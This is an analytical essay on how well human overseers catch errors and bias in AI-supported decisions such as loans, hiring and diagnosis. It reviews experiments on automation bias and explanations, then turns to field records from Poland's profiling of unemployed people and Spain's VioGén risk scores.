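A loan officer may have to notice that an AI system is unfair as well as catch individual errors, and a single decision is unlikely to reveal unfairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with people who do such work. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. For the job, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the loan, they received 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

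The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Participants' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. Those with the generic AI learned at the start that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so they could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman.

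The professionals followed the generic AI just as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, but they earned no more than the people who had no AI.

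Professionals deciding alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. Professionals deciding alone also favoured German applicants. The fair AI did not reduce this bias, and professionals using the generic AI discriminated against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. That seems right about how often people followed the advice, but the generic AI still changed who got the jobs and loans. A slight push in every decision can reverse the average outcome for women even if each decider ignores most of the advice, so a bank whose officers constantly override the system could still end up with the system's discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues also describe professionals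 overriding the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Those preferences did influence choices, but about as much with either AI as with none, so the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of people's prejudices.

The experiment may understate how careful a banker would be with a real loan, because the professionals earned only around five euros each and their experience was of little use in guessing how many sums a stranger could do. The warning, however, was unusually clear, and it still made people no less likely to follow the advice. Few providers would tell a bank that their product may lead its staff to discriminate.

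The researchers also held hour-long interviews and small workshops with 13 participants. These professionals were positive about AI for analysing data, less so for guiding decisions, and least so for judging "soft" qualities. They doubted it could grade an interview and thought they were better than AI at weighing an applicant's particular situation. They accepted AI support more easily for trivial decisions than for important ones.

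When asked about fairness, the participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of what was fair. This is the problem of fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues identified, and a clearer output or a better override button would not solve it. The participants also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which Article 14 does not require.

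### Doctors trained to question a language model

The strongest tests of awareness use people who have been given far more than an on-screen warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. One group received the recommendations unaltered. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other group.

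Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points per case.

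Twenty hours of training is probably more than most loan officers will get under a law that now only requires employers to support AI literacy. But everyone in the trial had the training, so we can't tell from it how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group without AI. Part of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than accepting bad advice, since a physician who correctly rejected a planted error still had to find the diagnosis alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

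A more specific warning seems to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who also had AI training. They too diagnosed six cases and could consult a language model, this time ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three other language models from different families.

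Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit could therefore be very small, and the trial doesn't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the coloured lights. I think the lights are the more likely cause, because a physician can't use a general figure to identify which of the six cases to distrust.

Unlike awareness of one's own bias, the coloured lights spared the physicians from having to work out where ChatGPT was wrong, because three other models had already flagged the doubtful cases. A bank could do the same by having a second system check the first and send disagreements to the loan officer. She would then depend on the second system to catch errors she would not notice herself, and if both systems made the same error, she would see a green light. The knee study also gives reason not to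 expect too much of such signals, because its clinicians had a coloured confidence signal for every scan and still went wrong most often where it indicated low confidence.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

An overseer can also add errors, as in the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a more accurate AI system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The loan officer corrects 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct decisions.

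- Without review there are 50 errors.
- She corrects 20 of them, which leaves 30.
- She overrides 3 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 28.5.
- With review there are 58.5 errors.

The bank would make fewer errors without its overseer, although she looks careful. She agrees with the AI system about 95 per cent of the time and catches two in five of its mistakes, but she overrides it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

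The condition from the earlier example, *e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*, also gives the highest wrong-override rate *b* that the bank can afford at a given error rate *e* and catch rate *a*:

*b* < *e* × *a* / (1 − *e*).

If the system errs in 5 per cent of cases and the officer catches 40 per cent of those errors, her wrong-override rate must stay below 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1 per cent, for her to correct more errors than she introduces. If the system errs in only 1 per cent of cases and her catch rate stays the same, the limit falls to 0.004/0.99, or about 0.4 per cent. In 1,000 cases she would then catch four errors, so she could overturn no more than three of the 990 correct outputs.

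Real overseers can meet the condition. In the knee study, the AI was wrong in 9.1 per cent of readings, and clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those. When the AI was right, they departed from its diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time. Overall, clinicians working with the AI made errors in 3.6 per cent of readings, fewer than the AI would have made alone. The experiment that produced the alarming 45.5 per cent figure is therefore also good evidence for human oversight.

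Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned more by accepting every AI recommendation. Earnings don't measure fairness, though, and someone who rejected the generic AI's recommendation in order to treat a woman equally may have lost money for a good reason.

Harm matters as well as the number of errors, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks. In the illustration, the officer removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so her review still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are on average more than 1.43 times as harmful as those she adds. An overseer who misses small mistakes but stops absurd ones could easily meet that threshold. The experiments rarely measure harm, as they mostly count all wrong answers equally.

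Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. They also warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Detectability may be the hardest of these factors to judge from an experiment. Researchers who plant errors in half of the cases give participants many chances to become suspicious, whereas a loan officer might see dozens of sound recommendations before a bad one. She may be less alert by then, or more careful because a real applicant is waiting. Records from working systems are better evidence of which effect is stronger.

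### When the overseer knows less than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, which is also when human oversight seems most natural, since the overseer is the expert. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

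Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported a new analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers, restricted to generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

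The relevant comparison depends on what the bank would do otherwise. If its loan officers used to decide alone, giving them AI advice will probably improve their decisions. If it would otherwise let the system decide alone, the officer has to improve on the system, and the second figure is a bad sign. That figure doesn't directly measure the harm done by oversight, though, because in some experiments the human did better than the AI. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average can predict the result at a particular bank.

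People can also fall short by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those with conventional resources scored 74 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

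The gap between physicians and AI has since become much wider on some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents as they question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly. The journalist 박 reports in *의사보다 낫네* (2026) that general physicians scored 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

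The comparison is a little unfair to medicine, because specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard, and none took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. But Article 14 does not require overseers to be top specialists, and a general physician is a realistic overseer for a diagnostic system.

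A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one, whereas in a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a general physician reviews 1,000 of the difficult cases and the system gets 170 wrong. She rejects 40 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, or 68, and finds the right diagnosis for 36 per cent of those, or about 24. If she also replaces just 3 per cent of the 830 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, she adds about 25 errors, which cancels out the gain.

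Someone who is less accurate than an AI system on average can still oversee it, because they may be right where it is wrong. In the knee study, general orthopaedic clinicians were right 79.0 per cent of the time alone and the AI about 90.9 per cent, but together they reached 95.5 per cent. This may be partly because the clinicians saw each patient's medical history as well as the scan, whereas the AI had been built to read scans.

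A loan officer can have the same kind of advantage if she knows that a missed payment is under dispute or has spoken to the applicant's employer. She can add much less if she looks at the same data as the system and tries to improve on its score. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis is consistent with this, since people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and experiments would still need to test whether dividing the work was the cause.

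## Experiments on whether explanations reduce over-reliance

A loan officer who has no extra information about an applicant might still catch a wrong score if she could see how the system reached it. The claim that oversight empowers users assumes that interpretable outputs improve their judgement. Researchers test this assumption by giving all participants the same advice and varying the information that comes with it.

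### Seeing the whole model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight, while others saw no formula. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

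In the first two experiments, participants had to guess what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those shown the two-feature formula guessed best, so they understood some of the model's logic. But they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature black box. Participants would have done better to follow the model on ordinary apartments, because its predictions there were more accurate than their adjusted ones.

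The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature formula makes this 726-square-foot apartment worth $638,000 more than a slightly larger one with one bedroom and one bathroom. Anyone who had read the formula could work out why the price was absurd, yet people who had seen a formula corrected the price less than people who had not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the formula put participants at a disadvantage. People busy with the formula may have overlooked the odd layout. Those who could predict the model well had also just worked out a high price themselves, and may have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but the disadvantage returned,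 so guessing cannot be the whole explanation. The disadvantage largely disappeared again when participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

A person needs a model's rule to predict its output, but she can notice its mistakes only by looking at the case and knowing something the rule leaves out. A loan officer may find the score more convincing because she can calculate the 41 points herself. A warning that the stated income is unusual for the applicant's job might help her more than the formula. The formula was still useful to the researchers, who read it to devise the absurd apartments. This suggests that a bank should let staff study the model when they have time to look for its weaknesses, but need not show the formula beside every file.

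### Knowing about a flaw without knowing the answer

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine described a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of how it worked and using it for several rounds. The experiment appears to be the one in *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), though the results there are more complicated.

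In each of 16 rounds, participants estimated how many dots an image contained, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three small patches and scaled up, but it always chose patches near the edges, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were far too low. One group saw the patches and read how the method worked. Another learned the true number after every round, a third got both kinds of help, and a fourth got neither.

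The explanation made people follow the bad advice less, contrary to the magazine's summary, but it did not make their estimates more accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), reported that the explanation made estimates less accurate. The researchers later found that this effect shrank greatly when they excluded implausibly low guesses, and they now conclude only that the explanation did not help. Learning the true number improved people's estimates. With both the explanation and the true number, people did about as well as with neither.

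Biermann and colleagues think the explanation let people detect the bias but not correct it. Someone who knows that an algorithm counts too few dots still doesn't know how many it missed. Among people who had only the explanation, the algorithm's estimate was better than the average participant's in 13 of the 16 rounds, so moving away from it often made their estimates worse. A loan officer who learns that the system underrates self-employed applicants has the same difficulty. She has reason to distrust a score of 41, but can't tell whether it should be 46, which is below the bank's cut-off, or 60, which is above it.

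Another group got both kinds of help, but in every second image the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate. These people followed the algorithm more closely on the evenly spread images, so they could tell when it was reliable. A bank would struggle to provide feedback like this, since it may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

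### When checking costs less than redoing the work

Early experiments also found that explaining single outputs often failed to reduce over-reliance. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Explanations, even ones written by humans, made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

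Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such explanations failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, a wrong decision costs *L* and a check that would catch it costs *c*, checking pays only when

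*c* < *e* × *L*.

Suppose one score in 20 is wrong and a wrong decision costs the bank €1,000. Checking a score is then worth up to €50. If the loan officer needs an hour to reassess the file, at a cost of €60, it makes sense to accept the score. If an explanation points her to the right page and she needs only ten minutes, at a cost of €10, it makes sense to check. But if the system improves until one score in 200 is wrong, a check is worth at most €5, which is less than the ten minutes cost. The officer also bears the effort of checking while the bank bears most of the loss from a wrong decision, so she may stop checking sooner than the bank would like.

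Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some people it also highlighted the route, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance on the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, because checking the highlighted route for walls is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

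The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. With SHAP values, the loan officer can look up whether the applicant missed a payment, but she can't check the −7 points attributed to it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises Fok and Weld's more general argument that people and AI together rarely outperform either alone, because explanations seldom let people verify the answer.

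### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model's explanation often contains facts that a person can check, so it might work more like the highlighted route. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and varied whether each came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

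| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on the right and wrong answers. People did so badly without help because the researchers had chosen questions that misled most people in a pilot study. Explanations made them agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

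Sources alone gave the best result here only because Theta was wrong so often. Adding an explanation improved results by 6.5 points when Theta was right and worsened them by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate model, sources with an explanation would do better once the model was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. With such a model, a bank that cares about the total number of errors might want both, while one that mainly wants its loan officers to catch wrong recommendations might leave the explanation out.

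Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent when they had sources but did not click. Across all questions with sources, participants took 2.1 minutes when they clicked and 1.1 when they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of these differences may come from the kind of people who did. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor ones might only make an answer look more trustworthy.

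Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them.

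People seem more willing to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The cost account would predict this if a short passage takes less effort to read than a website, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. The result suggests that the bank could show the relevant line of the payslip beside the model's claim about income instead of linking to a folder of documents.

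### Reasoning text and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task where people were likely to have nothing to check an answer against. They gave high-school graduates questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw the model's reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

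The results of Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 per cent of the right answers and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the reasoning text accepted 75.0 per cent of the right answers and 54.0 per cent of the wrong ones, so the text helped people recognise right answers without misleading them more often. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers to 74.0 per cent and of wrong ones to 58.0 per cent. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7 per cent of right answers and 46.9 per cent of wrong ones, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in any group.

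That last result is promising, but it could easily be due to chance. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent amounts to about seven judgements in a hundred. A bank could test the idea cheaply by having its model argue both for and against each loan.

Participants also rated whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, which DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer. Kim and colleagues found a similar misunderstanding when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many believed its explanations described roughly how it had reached its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. A loan officer may therefore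 feel that she understands the AI's logic when she has only read a good argument for its output.

### Displaying uncertainty

A system can state how likely its answer is to be right instead of explaining it. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two recent laboratory studies in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance or highlighting confidence helped users catch errors. In other experiments, marking uncertain words or withholding a direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. A simple, permanent disclaimer can also be effective.

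Even an accurate confidence figure does not show which recommendations are wrong. If the system marks 100 recommendations as 80 per cent certain and 20 of them are wrong, the loan officer's best policy is to accept all 100 if she has no other information. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, the figure alone justifies overriding the system only when it falls below 50 per cent. Similarly, in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that Palod and colleagues cite, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

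The figure is more useful for deciding where to spend time. If the figures are right, an officer who can examine 20 files properly will find more errors among recommendations marked 60 per cent than among those marked 95 per cent. Palod and colleagues also cite Xiong and colleagues, who found that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge.

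### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designers change when people see an AI's advice, or require them to do something before they see it. Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in 2021 with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that these measures significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations. But participants found the measures more demanding, and they trusted and preferred the ordinary explanations. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

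Accounts differ on whether these measures also lead people to reject good advice. Romeo and Conti write that when the AI was right, people did about as well as they did with ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that people also relied less on correct suggestions, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* likewise counts the experiment among those that reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. If the second account is right, staff at a bank that adopted such a measure might accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

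A 2023 study of radiologists and cardiologists, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, also found a trade-off. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own were more accurate, but they were misled more when the AI was wrong. Doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it, and when the AI agreed with them, they could come to trust it too much in later cases.

Deciding first also takes time, which may be its greatest drawback for a bank. The loan officer has to do most of the work the system was supposed to save in order to reach an independent view of every applicant. If she has two hundred files to clear in a day, she may enter a quick guess and then adopt the score. In another experiment in the review, people with less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion stayed closer to it. The bank could require a first decision only for applicants near the cut-off, where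 a few points matter, but it would miss applicants whose scores were wrong and far from the cut-off.

Two smaller changes look easier to adopt. Kupfer and colleagues gave 93 people a dashboard for choosing job candidates. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Emphasising their responsibility made no significant difference. People checked less when the dashboard showed a single matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse. A credit score of 41 is also a combined figure, and a bank could show its parts.

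### How consistent the findings are

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one experiment with 92 radiologists, maps highlighting suspicious areas of a mammogram improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In another, four types of explanation did not significantly help medical staff recognise wrong recommendations about chemotherapy.

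Findings differ more on why explanations fail. Jacobs and colleagues, who studied the prescription of antidepressants, found very simple explanations the most misleading, while Cecil and colleagues, who studied hiring, found that complex ones overloaded people. Romeo and Conti also see a tension between the findings of Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants did better when they had to think harder, and those of Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose participants did better with easier explanations. These findings seem compatible, because thinking harder about the case can reveal an error, and an easier explanation leaves more attention for the case.

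Three studies in the review found no general tendency to follow the AI. Police officers, for example, tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement. An explanation would have to persuade them to take good advice they disagree with, rather than reduce over-reliance.

The review covers only peer-reviewed journal articles, so it excludes conference papers such as the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It is therefore stronger evidence about scores and image classifiers than about language models. The newer experiments broadly agree with it on explanations that merely argue for an answer. Their results are more encouraging for evidence that people can check, although Kim and colleagues found that most people will not follow a link to it.

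### From online participants to trained overseers

Most of these experiments tested people who could not easily judge the answer. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer, and Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could not work out the solution. This isolates the effect of an explanation, but Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence. An experienced loan officer may notice a false claim about income that an online participant would accept, and may also have less use for the explanation. Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only DeepSeek-R1's answer judged it correctly 80.0 per cent of the time on the few exam questions they said they could answer at once, compared with 46.7 per cent on questions they could not solve.

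The experiments with radiologists show that explanations can mislead even experts. They do not show how a professional would use the same tool after a year, by which time she may have learned where it usually fails or stopped reading its explanations. Kim and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 15 minutes. Gaube and colleagues describe real overseers as people whom an organisation appoints, trains and embeds in its structures. The organisation also decides whether they may phone an applicant or ask a colleague, which participants in online experiments cannot do.

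Overseers must also decide which outputs to examine. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses, and they asked for more insight into its abilities and how it reached its decisions. The workshops did not measure whether that insight would have helped them find more errors. It might do so by helping them decide where to look, but an experiment that shows participants one answer at a time would miss this benefit.

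## Records and trials from working decision systems

Experiments leave out many of the pressures on a real overseer. A loan officer at a bank has a queue of files, a manager who sees her statistics, and applicants who may badly need the money. Many organisations log how often their staff change a system's output, and those figures reflect these pressures. But the logs rarely show whether each output was right, which an experimenter knows from the start.

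Without that, an override rate is hard to interpret. If *e* is again the system's error rate, and the overseer rejects a share *a* of its wrong outputs and *b* of its correct ones, the override rate is

*o* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*,

and the log contains only *o*. Suppose the officers at two banks each change 50 scores out of 1,000. At the first bank, the system gets 50 scores wrong and the officers change exactly those. At the second, it gets 300 wrong and the officers pick files more or less at random, so they correct 15 errors and spoil 35 good scores, which leaves 320 errors. Both banks report an override rate of 5 per cent.

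The override rate does limit the share of errors that officers can correct. They cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so *a* can be at most *o*/*e*. If they change 1 per cent of outputs and 20 per cent are wrong, they correct at most one error in 20. So if separate evidence shows that the system is often wrong, a very low override rate means that officers are leaving most of its errors uncorrected.

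That evidence is harder to get in the field than in a laboratory. A bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a decision can change the outcome that was predicted. If the police protect a woman because she has a high risk score, and nobody attacks her, the score may look wrong even though the protection prevented an attack.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

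From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people in the second profile could apply for the widest range of services. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, for which most job centres had almost nothing to offer. The system was a fixed scoring table without machine learning, but the counsellor who used it, much like the loan officer, received an output and had the power to change it.

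The software filled in eight of the table's 24 questions, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. The counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and picked the closest of several preset answers to each. The software then scored each answer, calculated the person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, and displayed a profile. If the counsellor disagreed, she could change the profile, but she was supposed to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that the system recorded all such changes.

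Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles in the early ministry figures, and later counts were higher but still below 4 per cent. They knew about the option, since 49.3 per cent of them had used it at least once, but they had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question she had to ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In terms of the cost account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested on mazes, an override took the counsellor's time and carried some risk for her, while the unemployed person bore the consequences of a wrong profile.

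There is good evidence that many profiles deserved review. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that they had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to their analyses. The ministry wanted about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others, and adjusted the formula until it produced roughly that split. It never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The state audit office concluded that the system was ineffective and could discriminate. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile.

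It is not obvious what a "correct" profile would be under such a formula, but suppose, modestly, that one profile in ten was unsuitable for the person who got it. At an override rate of 0.58 per cent, counsellors could have corrected at most 5.8 per cent of the unsuitable profiles. Even a rate of 4 per cent would have left at least six in ten of them uncorrected. The quality of the profiles therefore cannot explain such a low override rate here, and it is much more likely that counsellors accepted them blindly or with resignation.

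The override rate also understates how much the counsellors decided. The list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought employers would object to the missing address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. A counsellor who picks her answers with a profile in mind overrides the system before it produces a score, and the log records the case as an acceptance. A loan officer who types in the applicant's income could steer the result in the same way. Some of this steering may have helped jobseekers, but they could not check. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the preset answers from them, and they had no right of appeal.

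Under the ministry's training materials, counsellors could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between an unemployed person's attitude and "his answers". Overrides made on these grounds guard against dishonest answers but don't correct a formula that scores honest answers badly.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same system, argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the overseer's surroundings. It groups the factors that shaped the counsellors' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A notice for one of Sztandar-Sztanderska's talks, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Human in the Loop* (2025), describes frontline staff as over-relying on the algorithm's advice and calls for additional safeguards. Her emphasis on the overseer's surroundings seems right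 for Poland, because a clear explanation of every profile would not have made the interviews any longer.

Although 80 per cent of job centres wanted changes to the system and 44 per cent called it useless in their daily work, the counsellors' overrides did not stop it. The government abolished it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used.

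### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) reports more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women since July 2007. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the aggressor, the woman and her children, and the system returns a risk level with corresponding protective measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest level and give her an alarm button at the highest. The official then in charge of VioGén declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

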